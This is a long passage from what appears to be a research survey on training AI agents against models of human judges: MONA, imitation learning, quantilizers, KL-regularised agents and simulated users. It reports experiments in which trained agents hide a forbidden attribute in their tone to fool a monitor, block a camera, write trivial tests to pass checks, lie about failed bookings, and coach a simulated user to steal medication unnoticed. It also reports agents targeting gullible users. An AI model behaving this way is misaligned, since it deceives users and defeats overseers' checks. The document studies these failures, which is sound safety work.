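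The users in this study were simulated, so the researchers could compare the network's predictions with the truth. They scored each recommender by adding up engagement under the users' actual preferences and the two reference points. A recommender trained on the network's simulated users scored 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, while engagement under the users' actual preferences fell only from 6.40 to 5.48. The network's own estimates of these scores were 7.17 and 15.15, which ranked the two recommenders correctly but gave the manipulative one more than double its true score. Carroll and colleagues also designed their simulation to reward manipulation, and they expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways.

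### Approval in foresight

Decoupled approval assumes that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term value. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, introduces a training method for language-model agents that requires the same of its overseer. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with all the rewards that follow it, so an early step can be rewarded for setting up a later trick. MONA credits a step only with its immediate reward plus the overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must judge this before seeing the outcome.

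Using the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, the researchers prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones. The agent therefore still has a reason to manipulate the overseer about the current step, but no reason to use that step to prepare to deceive the overseer at the next.

MONA was tested in three settings, and in the two that used language models, the overseer was also a language model. In one, an agent wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor programs that passed them. The MONA agent got lower scores during training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

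In the loan setting, the agent rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own rewritten version. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, and a frozen language model penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent almost never triggered the penalty, yet it scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the debt-to-income ratio as "very low". For an otherwise identical English applicant, it wrote that the thin margin "needs careful consideration". When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's decisions got much worse, while the MONA agent's did not.

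The remaining setting was a grid world where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while monitored by a camera. Agents with a long planning horizon blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, but the MONA agent did not.

The protection disappears if the overseer's approval depends on outcomes. In a further experiment on loans, the researchers replaced the overseer's foresight with a simulation in which a frozen model read the rewritten application and made the decision. The agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of the text, which influenced the frozen model's decisions. A modelled judge that scores a plan by simulating people's responses to it could reintroduce the problem, even if the simulated people never change.

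MONA can keep a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good, which is Demski's competence problem in practice. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty producing that move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose exploits developers could still mostly detect and correct.

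It is less clear how well MONA works with an imperfect learned overseer. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reran the camera task with approval from trained classifiers. In the reference results from the original project, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with perfect approval led to the intended behavior in 99.9%. Heath's best learned overseer produced no cheating, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were small pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent had barely learned to push a box and had little chance to learn to block the camera, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence about the overseer.

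### What replacing the person gains in practice

Training against a model avoids harming the people who would otherwise take part. Williams and colleagues' assistants lied about bookings to simulated users, so no real traveler missed a flight. Carroll and colleagues simulate users because testing an unsafe recommender on real ones is costly and may harm them. The agent also loses its incentive to change a real person, but it may keep its habits and flatter real customers if flattery worked on simulated ones.

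A developer can also freeze a model. A person who talks to an assistant every day for a year may gradually adopt its views, while a frozen model starts every conversation from the same state. Freezing also stops the agent from influencing the model through the annotators who train it, but it doesn't protect the program's code or stored scores, which need ordinary computer security. It also makes it easier for an agent to search for outputs the judge overrates, because the judge never changes.

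A model keeps no memory between runs, so a developer can have it judge the same reply again with different information. If the judge rates a booking assistant's message highly, but rates it poorly once the prompt includes the log of tool calls, then the first rating relied on the assistant's own account. A developer can't repeat the test this way with a real customer, who would remember the first reading. Rerunning the judge exposes false evidence only where the developer has a record that the assistant did not write.

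A developer who finds that the modelled judge overrates four-paragraph apologies can correct the error by adding counterexamples and retraining it, but this removes only the errors that someone notices. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. The agent that learned to nudge its blocks past the tampering detector is an example.

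Finally, a modelled judge leaves real people available as a check. If an agent has trained only against a model, people who have never dealt with it can rate a sample of its outputs, and the gap between their ratings and the model's estimates the modelling error. Their ratings cannot reveal inherited error, because a false report of a successful booking would fool them too. The check also loses some of its independence each time a developer acts on it. A developer who trains twenty versions and releases the one people rate highest is selecting on their ratings. This applies far less pressure than training on the ratings directly, but it still favors whichever version is best at winning people over.

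## The case for copying people instead of seeking their approval

Every design so far chooses outputs by a score from a customer, a frozen model or an overseer who approves steps in advance. In a third approach, the agent uses no score. It uses a model of a person to predict what that person would do in its place, and then does it. The model will still contain errors, but the agent doesn't search for outputs that exploit them.

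For the booking assistant, a modelled judge predicts how the customer would rate a reply, while an imitator predicts what an employee of the travel company would write after seeing the booking tool return an error. Developers can train the imitator on records of employees' chats, much as they fine-tune some user simulators on real users' messages.

### Matching a distribution or maximizing a score

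Let p(a) be the probability that an employee gives reply a in some situation, π(a) the probability that the agent gives it, and M(a) the modelled judge's score for it. The two objectives are:

- imitation: choose π to minimize Σ p(a) log(p(a)/π(a));
- approval: choose π to maximize Σ π(a) M(a).

Both sums run over all possible replies. The imitation sum is a KL divergence, averaged over the employee's replies because those make up the training data. It is 0 only when the agent gives each reply exactly as often as the employee does. The approval sum is largest when the agent gives the top-scoring reply every time.

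Suppose 1,000 employees have faced the failed booking. Of these, 900 simply reported the failure, 99 also offered another flight, and one claimed that the booking had gone through. A judge modelled on the customer gives these replies scores of 3, 6 and 9. An agent that imitates the employees lies in one chat out of 1,000, while an agent that maximizes the judge's approval lies in all of them.

An error in the judge can also affect many more chats than an error in the imitator. If the imitator wrongly puts the rate of lying at 2 in 1,000 instead of 1, it lies in one extra chat per 1,000, but if the judge wrongly gives some strange reply a 10, the agent sends that reply to every customer. The customer's verdict doesn't appear in the imitation objective, so the imitator flatters customers only as much as employees do. But it also copies the employees' faults, and a company whose staff often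 hide failed bookings would get an imitator that often hides them.

### Where exact copying breaks down

Paul Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agent, considered this design in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital. He calls such an agent a copycat and thinks the idea is more sensible than it first appears. It is unclear what it would mean for a person to be in the AI's situation, so Christiano suggests imagining that the person operates the AI by remote control and produces outputs in the same format. The person may know things that the AI cannot observe, but the AI can still predict the person's behavior from what it does observe.

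People may also be bad at the task. Robots already perform movements that a person would find very hard to control by hand. Christiano proposes imitating a person who has help from an AI. One system might perform basic motions while the person strings them together, and a second system would train on the records.

In return, the developer gets a safety property that is easy to understand. The copycat never does anything its user wouldn't do, so it won't scheme to take over the world unless the user would.

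Christiano nevertheless considers the approach seriously flawed, because people and machines have different abilities. He imagines a person training a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail almost exactly as the person does. The best copy is then a robot that fails every time. Averaged over the robot's behavior, the KL divergence from the person's behavior is log 20, or about 3 nats, for constant failure, but infinite for slow success, because the person never stacks the blocks slowly. The developer wants slow success, and so doesn't even want the safety property to hold exactly.

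An imitator that writes text can run into the same problem. Employees of the travel company may often write "I've just called the airline" after making a call. An imitator with no telephone will write it too, because the sentence is common in the records, but even an accurate copy of the employees' words will be false when the imitator writes it.

The obvious response to the flaws in direct imitation is to go back to maximization. A developer could infer the person's goal from their behavior and train the agent to pursue it, or have a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behavior. Christiano thought this was sensible and the only response researchers really understood. But it again gives the agent a target to exploit, so he still wanted to try to repair direct imitation.

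### Could an imitator learn to plan?

The imitation objective contains no search for errors, but a network trained on it might develop a search of its own. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should come to approximate the process behind them, which involves planning. The approximation won't be exact. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, and the model may learn to plan without that limit. The model could then have different goals from the person's and instrumental reasons to do dangerous things. Krueger was unsure how much this matters, because the mistakes might be fairly harmless and developers might be able to restrict the model to forms that don't plan.

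Cohen and Hutter (2025) are more confident, arguing in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a highly advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. An imitator that took control and allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor copy of anyone, which training pushes it away from being.

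Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's worry as a claim about simplicity. "Do X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a human would", so the imitator might learn the simpler idea and take over the world to make sure of achieving X. They reply that the imitator has to fit all its training data. A theory in which people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few is more complicated than one in which they always act like people. Even very careful human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like optimal planning.

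This reply depends on what the records contain. If people in them passed up chances to take more money or control, a planner without limits would have predicted their behavior badly, and training would have corrected it. If no such chance came up, planners with and without the limits would have made the same predictions, so training could not have favored either. Krueger's example is hardest to dismiss in the second case.

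Cohen and Hutter also consider a planner that forms inside the network, imitates well during training to preserve itself, and pursues its own goals after release. They argue that during training such a planner would only pass along the predictions of whatever part of the network does the imitating. A part that always answered "yes" could do the same job, so training updates should gradually replace the planner or put its parameters to better use. They don't claim this is conclusive, because the argument depends on the network's architecture.

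Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is limited to extinction. An imitator could be safe in that sense and still tell the same lies employees tell. They want regulators to restrict agents that plan over the long term without imposing the same rules on imitators. Many of today's AI systems don't fit neatly into either category, because developers train them first to imitate and then for reward.

### Choosing among the things people do

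Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. The agent starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person might be to take each one. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1, this is plain imitation. As q approaches 0, the agent becomes an optimizer that can choose only actions with nonzero probability in the trusted distribution.

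A quantilizer discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the probability of the rest, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. If each action has some hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, then

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

If the trusted distribution has an expected cost of one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 100 times that, or one in ten thousand. This bound holds however badly the judge scores the actions, and the designers don't need to know which actions are costly or why. Taylor also shows that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way.

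In the example of the 1,000 employees, the judge ranks the one lie first, then the 99 offers of another flight, then the 900 plain reports. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws from the top 100 replies. It offers another flight in 99% of chats, compared with 9.9% for the imitator, and lies in 1%, compared with 0.1%. With q = 0.01 it draws from the top 10 and lies in 10% of chats. With q = 0.001 it always lies. Some selection greatly improves the service, but stronger selection only replaces the offers with lies. The bound is useful only if bad actions are much rarer than q.

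According to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One problem is that the increases in probability multiply across rounds. If an agent quantilizes each of ten successive messages with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of messages can become up to ten billion times as likely. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits an action's true value into the score the agent sees and a hidden part. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score can overrate actions by any amount but underrate them only by a limited amount. If the score can also underrate actions without limit, people's good record may depend on ordinary actions whose hidden benefits outweigh the hidden harm of others. A quantilizer might discard the beneficial actions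 and keep the harmful ones, so only plain imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested the method in three simulated games, each with a flawed score. In the pinball game, a conventional reinforcement learner found that it could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey had chosen to treat as undesirable. In a game with a hopping robot, the score rewarded leaning forward, and the learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers outperformed the reinforcement learners on the true objective in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than plain imitation in the hopping game, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theory provided a guarantee.

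Turner and Baker's question about who supplies the trusted range also remains. Human behavior is the natural choice, but nobody can write down the probability that a person would take each possible action, so a learned model has to estimate it. An author at Forethought, a research organization, describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

Developers already do something related when they train language models with a KL penalty, which keeps the agent close to a model that learned to imitate human text. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this can fail when the agent stays close to a model of trusted people instead of to the people themselves.

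Suppose employees never send an empty message, but the imitator can't rule it out and gives it a probability of 1%. This barely harms the imitator's accuracy, because its divergence from the employees, averaged over what employees do, is only 0.01 nats. An agent that always sends empty messages diverges from the imitator by only about 4.6 nats, but its divergence from the employees is infinite. The agent can therefore stay fairly close to an imitator that very closely matches the employees and still do something no employee would ever do.

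Even with more training data, a careful imitator should remain unsure about situations that nobody has recorded. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues analyze an idealized imitator that predicts what a person will do by averaging over every computer program that could have produced the person's recorded behavior, giving shorter programs more weight.

Any program that fits the data can be extended with a clause that tells it to seek the highest reward once some event E has happened. Until E happens, the longer program makes the same predictions as the original and fits equally well. Its weight is lower only by a factor that depends on the length of the clause. When E happens, the imitator therefore has to give some probability to seeking reward. The agent can then adopt that behavior completely, and the switch adds to its KL divergence from the imitator only once.

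The main theorem shows that this cost is at most the total length of the shortest descriptions of the reward function, the event and one further number, plus a constant. The limit doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen or how well the people in that data behaved. More data helps only because it leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. The simplest new thing that happened to an adult last month is probably more complicated than the simplest new thing in their second month of life. But the paper also proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. The paper compares this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions missing from enormous datasets.

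No developer can build this idealized imitator, so the researchers also tried an ordinary language model. They used the base version of Mixtral, which had learned only to predict text, as the imitator. They also had it play a student in a conversation, with the agent as the teacher. A small classifier rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as reward. The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation and designed the network so that it could not exceed it.

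With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored an empty reply at a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. Once the transcript showed a pattern of silence, the imitator predicted more silence, so staying silent took up almost none of the rest. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it tried the same strategy with partial success.

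GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as a judge, preferred the original Mixtral teacher's transcripts to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairwise comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to do things that the imitator would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent stayed within its budget relative to the imitator but not relative to the people who wrote the training text. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the agent was silent about as often or more often, even though its budget per word was smaller.

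The experiment supports the claim that an agent can amplify simple behavior that its imitator fails to rule out. It doesn't test the further claim that behavior earning nearly the highest possible reward tends to be simple, because silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The reward was also crude, and the researchers did only seven training runs, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little. They suggest the effect helps explain the overoptimization Gao and colleagues measured.

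### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes a repair that changes what the imitator does when it is unsure. This imitator also keeps a weighted list of hypotheses about how the person behaves, but instead of averaging them, it takes those with substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. When these hypotheses disagree, the minimums add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks the person to choose.

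They illustrate this with a travel agency whose three fussy clients need restaurant recommendations. For each request, the travel agent decides whether the restaurant should have plenty of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties and photogenic food. She chooses by intuition and varies her choices from night to night. The imitator considers about half a million hypotheses about her habits. At one point in a run, its leading hypotheses assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of features for the second client, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. A client quits when there is strong evidence that the recommendations no longer fit the client's tastes.

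Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps included a client request, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4% of the recommendations.

The cautious imitator gives each action the minimum probability that any leading hypothesis assigns it. If the true description of the person is among those hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. An optimizing agent that stays within some KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the person, and can never do something the person would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

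This guarantee holds only if the true description is among the hypotheses, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that some mismatch between a computer model and a real person is unavoidable. The designers also have to choose the cutoff for which hypotheses count, and choosing well requires an estimate of how much weight the true description had at the start. If the cutoff is too high, the imitator may drop the true description, but lowering it makes the imitator ask for help more often.

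The proven limits are also very loose. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the sum of the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking for help, over all time, has a finite expected value, so requests become rarer. But if all half a million hypotheses in the travel example start with equal weight, the theorem's limit on that sum is about 2 × 10^50. The sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768, so the theorem doesn't constrain the run, and the good result there comes from the experiment. A similar theorem shows that events very unlikely under the person stay unlikely under the imitator, but the bound improves only slowly as the event becomes rarer. This theorem also assumes that the world reacts to an action the same way whether the person or the imitator chose it, which may not hold for customers who know they are talking to a machine.

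Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator for language. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues think an ensemble of models might approximate the list of leading hypotheses. They are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities.

The design also needs a real person who can answer. A pure imitator has no incentive to influence that person's answers, because it gets no reward for them. An agent trained for reward, with a budget limiting how far it can depart from the imitator, may have an incentive if some of the person's choices lead to more reward than others. The budget limits how much the agent can steer the person, but within that limit the original problem with a live judge returns.

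### What copying gives up

An imitator can be valuable without exceeding the people it copies. A travel company may need only a copy of a good employee that could handle a million chats at once. Developers who want AI to design a better battery run into Demski's competence problem again. With the cautious imitator as a safeguard, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues expect "decently-superhuman performance" rather than the best that an unrestricted agent could achieve.

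In a quantilizer, the parameter q sets this tradeoff. With q = 0.01, it can regularly produce work that a person manages about once in a hundred attempts, provided that the judge can recognize it. To regularly produce something a person would manage once in a billion attempts, it needs a q of one billionth, and the bound then allows expected harm to increase a billionfold. When the selection is this narrow, the agent's behavior depends almost entirely on which actions the judge ranks highest, and so on the judge's errors.

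Training a model to imitate a person who has AI help, as Christiano suggests, could make the model more capable without adding a score to the training objective. But the model could still learn to exploit errors in human judgment, depending on how the person uses the help. If an employee asks an AI for twenty drafts of a reply and sends the one that looks best, the replies on record will tend to look better than they are. An imitator trained on them will learn to write such replies, even though its training never rewarded approval.

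## Whether an accurate model also copies human weaknesses

A model of a judge can pick up human weaknesses more directly than an imitator can, because predicting what a person will like includes predicting what they will like for bad reasons. Better modelling reduces the modelling error, M − H, but not the inherited error, H − V.

### What a better model changes

Suppose an agent draws 1,000 replies and keeps the one that its modelled judge scores highest. Each score is the sum of the reply's true value, which has a variance of 1, and inherited error and modelling error, which each have a variance of 0.25. The three are independent and normally distributed around zero, so the scores have a variance of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 1.22. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning reply scores about 3.97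 on average. Each component contributes to that score in proportion to its variance, so true value accounts for two thirds of it, or 2.65, and each error for one sixth, or 0.66.

If the model copies the person perfectly, the variance of its scores falls to 1.25. By the same calculation, the winning reply then has a true value of 2.90 and an inherited error of 0.72. The table adds two other judges for comparison, and all figures are rounded.

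| Judge | True value of the winner | Inherited error | Modelling error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with both errors | 2.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 3.97 |
| Perfect copy of the person | 2.90 | 0.72 | 0 | 3.62 |
| Model that discounts half of the person's error | 3.14 | 0.39 | −0.20 | 3.34 |
| Judge who is always right | 3.24 | 0 | 0 | 3.24 |

The perfect copy gives the user a better reply, and its score overstates the reply's value by 0.72 instead of 1.32. But the winning reply also contains more human error than the one chosen by the imperfect model. Modelling error had acted as noise, which made the search worse at finding both good replies and replies that people overrate. Removing the noise improves both by the same proportion, so the winning reply's true value is four times the human error it contains, with or without the noise.

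More accurate modelling clearly helps here because the model's mistakes are assumed to be unrelated to the person's. That assumption fails for the judge that discounts half of the person's error, which might be a model that rewards confident replies only half as much as people do. This judge copies the person less accurately than the perfect model does, but it judges better, and training it to match people more closely would lower the winner's true value from 3.14 to 2.90. To build such a judge on purpose, a developer has to know where people go wrong.

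The assumed variances also describe a very good human judge, whose verdicts correlate with the truth at 0.89. For the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming study, the correlation was 0.49. With a judge that weak, the same arithmetic gives a winner with a true value of about 1.6 and an inherited error of about 5.0, even if the model of the judge is perfect. This is only a rough illustration, because neither program correctness nor human error follows a bell curve. Mistakes in particular tend to cluster, as when nearly every customer who reads a false report of a successful booking believes it.

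### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues trained language models on the ratings of simulated users in four kinds of conversation, and the booking assistant comes from one of them.

| Conversation | The simulated user | What earned high ratings | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Strongly wants to do something harmful, such as drinking or stealing | Encouragement | 1 |
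| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hiding the failure | 2 |
| Advice | Wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Getting the user to try it, because the simulation made the experience pleasant | 2 |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Strong agreement | 1 |

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 opening situations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, served as the assistant. In three of the four settings, a copy of the same model was also prompted to take the user's perspective and rate the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini instead in the advice setting because Llama's reactions there weren't realistic enough. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the assistant on both groups, and repeated the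 cycle until ratings stopped rising.

The assistant had already received safety training and at first behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few cycles it was encouraging harm, and its replies grew more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a simulated pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy and replacing it once she won. The trained assistant called the plan clever and advised her to watch the inventory closely so that nobody would notice. The researchers found the same pattern in larger models when they repeated the training with Google's Gemma 2, in sizes up to 27 billion parameters.

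It isn't plausible that every therapy user would reward such replies, so the researchers also tested a mix in which most users gave sensible ratings and a minority gave exploitable ones. The assistant could read a short profile of each user, and these profiles described exploitable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the assistant learned to encourage harm in that group and to behave properly with everyone else. The objective favors this because encouraging harm raises ratings from exploitable users and lowers them from sensible ones, so a policy that tells the two groups apart gets the highest total.

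In a follow-up, half the users were exploitable, and the profiles distinguished them only by saying that they liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned the harmful behavior faster than it had from profiles that mentioned gullibility, perhaps because describing someone as gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful. In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, so the assistant had to tell them apart by their reactions. It encouraged harm in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

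Some assistants also wrote out their reasoning before each reply. They nearly always justified harmful encouragement as being for the user's good, sometimes after misreading what the user wrote. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning induced by training. They warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer. They also used an extreme prompt to get more than vague justifications.

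The study does not show that a model fitted to real people would have these weaknesses, because the researchers wrote the weaknesses into the simulation. They told Claude to create gullible characters, gave the two groups of users different rating instructions, and made the booking tool fail every time. They acknowledge that some of this is unrealistic. The experiment does show that if a judge rewards harm in some identifiable situation, fairly crude training can teach an AI to find that situation, even if it is rare. To connect this to real people, the researchers rely on the claim that at least a small fraction of real users give such feedback. That is hard to dispute, since some people like having their views confirmed and a few may deliberately reward harmful replies.

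### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of training on user ratings without the harm. They first mixed in examples from two public datasets of preferences about safe and harmful replies, but this helped little, even when those examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones before training. They tried four versions. The first used a general instruction to look for harm, the second used a written list of principles, and the third rated harm on a five-point scale and removed anything above 2. The fourth instead kept the harmful conversations as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't work.

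In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer customers away from the trip instead, which the researchers consider harder to detect. They had expected filtering to work here because the filter could see the failed tool call and its prompt specifically warned that hiding errors from the user is deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, the conversations that passed the filter were much less harmful than the assistant's average output, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline cases that remained.

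Public benchmarks mostly failed to detect the change. One tested whether a model changes its answers to 1,070 quiz questions when the user suggests an answer. Another measured whether its feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes more positive when the user claims to like the work. A third measured toxicity by having the models complete 400 unfinished sentences, 25 times each. Training on exploitable ratings often left all these scores unchanged, and when only 2% of therapy users were exploitable, the scores did not differ from the original model's. The benchmarks include no one like the gullible pharmacist, so the conditions that trigger the harmful behavior never arise.

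Adding safety data made this worse, because it improved benchmark scores without reducing harmful behavior in the therapy setting. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have concluded that the safety data had worked. Other tests did show that the learned behavior was general. For example, an assistant trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings when the researchers moved it to the booking setting.

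### Living through a conversation or only reading it

This experiment uses two kinds of modelled judge, which differ in how an agent can influence them. The simulated user takes part in the conversation and receives everything the assistant writes as input for its later messages and ratings, so the assistant can influence it much as it would a person.

The advice setting shows this most clearly, because the simulation included the user's decision. After the assistant replied, a model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead with an action, such as trying smoking, and the simulation used a probability based on that estimate to decide at random whether they did. If the user went ahead, later ratings tended to go up. The assistant learned to leave out the negative consequences, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The simulation had preserved the incentive to change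 the person, and that incentive shaped the trained assistant.

The alternative is a judge that keeps the person's original standards, such as a model of the customer as they were before the chat began. The agent can't wear this judge down over several messages and can affect it only through what the judge reads.

An uninfluenced judge still has whatever weaknesses the person had beforehand. The therapy and politics conversations lasted only one turn, so the simulated users had no earlier replies to be influenced by. They rated agreement highly because they had wanted it from the start, and fresh copies of the same users would do the same. Williams and colleagues call the behavior feedback gaming rather than tampering for a related reason. In their view, the assistant exploits a flaw in how users rate replies, whereas tampering suggests a deeper and more lasting change to the users themselves.

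For such users, the improvement has to come from modelling a different reader. The filter in this study was an outside reader that, unlike the simulated users, was not seeking encouragement. It detected most of the harm in the therapy conversations but missed the gentler steering in the booking and advice conversations, which an outsider could easily mistake for ordinary caution.

Reading a reply can also influence the judge. If an argument in the reply would convince the customer, a faithful model of the customer that reads it should be convinced too. A developer could instead show the judge a neutral description of the reply, but someone has to write it accurately.

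### From simulated people to real ones

Whether manipulation learned on simulated people works on real ones depends on how accurately the simulation reproduces human weaknesses. Suppose the assistant learns that mentioning the weather makes simulated customers abandon their trips. If real customers react the same way, the assistant has learned to manipulate people by training only on simulations. If they don't, it has exploited a modelling error, and mentioning the weather will probably annoy customers without changing their minds. Some tactics may also work on real customers but not on simulated ones, and training gives the assistant no reason to learn those.

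A more accurate simulator increases the share of tactics that carry over to real people. Simulators are also useful because of this carryover. In *Moloch's Bargain*, a study of language models that compete for audiences, El and Zou (2025) cite a growing body of work suggesting that training on simulated users holds substantial promise, and they describe the aim as transfer from simulation to reality. If a simulator is accurate enough for an assistant to learn which explanations customers find clear, the assistant may also learn which excuses they accept.

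*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) describes the danger of people deliberately using simulators this way. Its language models imitate how particular people comment online, and after fine-tuning they perform strongly with only 5 to 10 examples of a user's past activity. Public posts supply enough examples for an attacker to impersonate someone convincingly without breaking into their account. The paper warns that better simulation could help attackers run crowds of fake accounts and tailor persuasive content to people with a particular background or ideology.

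However, writing comments like a particular person is a different skill from being persuaded like that person. A simulator could reproduce someone's vocabulary and political views perfectly and still be persuaded by different arguments than the real person would be. Scores for imitating messages are therefore weak evidence of how well a simulator reproduces a person's susceptibility to persuasion. A direct test would compare how much the same messages shift the opinions of simulated and real people.

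Williams and colleagues didn't test their assistants on real users. Deploying them repeatedly to collect real feedback would have been expensive and might have raised ethical problems. They cite Wen and colleagues' finding that training for approval can make a model better at misleading real evaluators, and argue that the effect is probably stronger on users, because an assistant knows more about them. That finding supports the general claim that training on approval can produce behavior that fools people, but it doesn't show that the particular tactics learned in the simulations would work.

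Their results probably understate what stronger training would do. They also tried conversations of up to 10 turns, but training became unstable and the harm wasn't much greater than in short conversations. They expect manipulation to become more effective as training methods for long conversations improve.

### How close modelling people comes to manipulating them

So far, the model of a person has sat outside the agent and scored it. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of MIRI argue for caution about any design that relies on models of people. They distinguish what people would want on reflection (corresponding to V) from the procedures that evaluate it, such as approval after a short look (corresponding to H). The models they worry about predict H.

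Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an advanced AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. Its developers test it on invented cities, and the designs look good and come with supporting arguments. How strong this evidence is depends on how the system produced the designs. If it knew about transit but nothing about people's judgment, a design that looks good to people probably is good. If it used a model of what people approve of, the design may look good because the system aimed for approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the second case to a student who prepares by studying past tests, whose score is then weaker evidence of how well they know the material.

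In the worked example, a traffic simulation picks the best of 1,000 designs, and its errors are as large as the human reviewer's but unrelated to them. The winner has a true value of 2.90, and the reviewer also scores it 2.90 on average, because the reviewer's errors played no part in the choice. If a perfect model of the reviewer picks the design instead, the true value is again 2.90, but the reviewer scores it 3.62. The designs are equally good, but the reviewer can check the result only when the simulation made the choice.

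Kumar and Garrabrant accept that developers also lose some independence whenever they reject a design and adjust the system, but expect this to matter much less than a system optimizing against a model of its reviewers.

Their other main worry is mistakes in building the system. They write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". A system that can predict which mistakes people will make has most of what it needs to cause them, so a small error in its goals could lead it to manipulate people instead of helping them. A system that knows only about transistors would be much less able to manipulate anyone, whatever its goals. They also suggest that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, in which case manipulating the model would be wrong in its own right.

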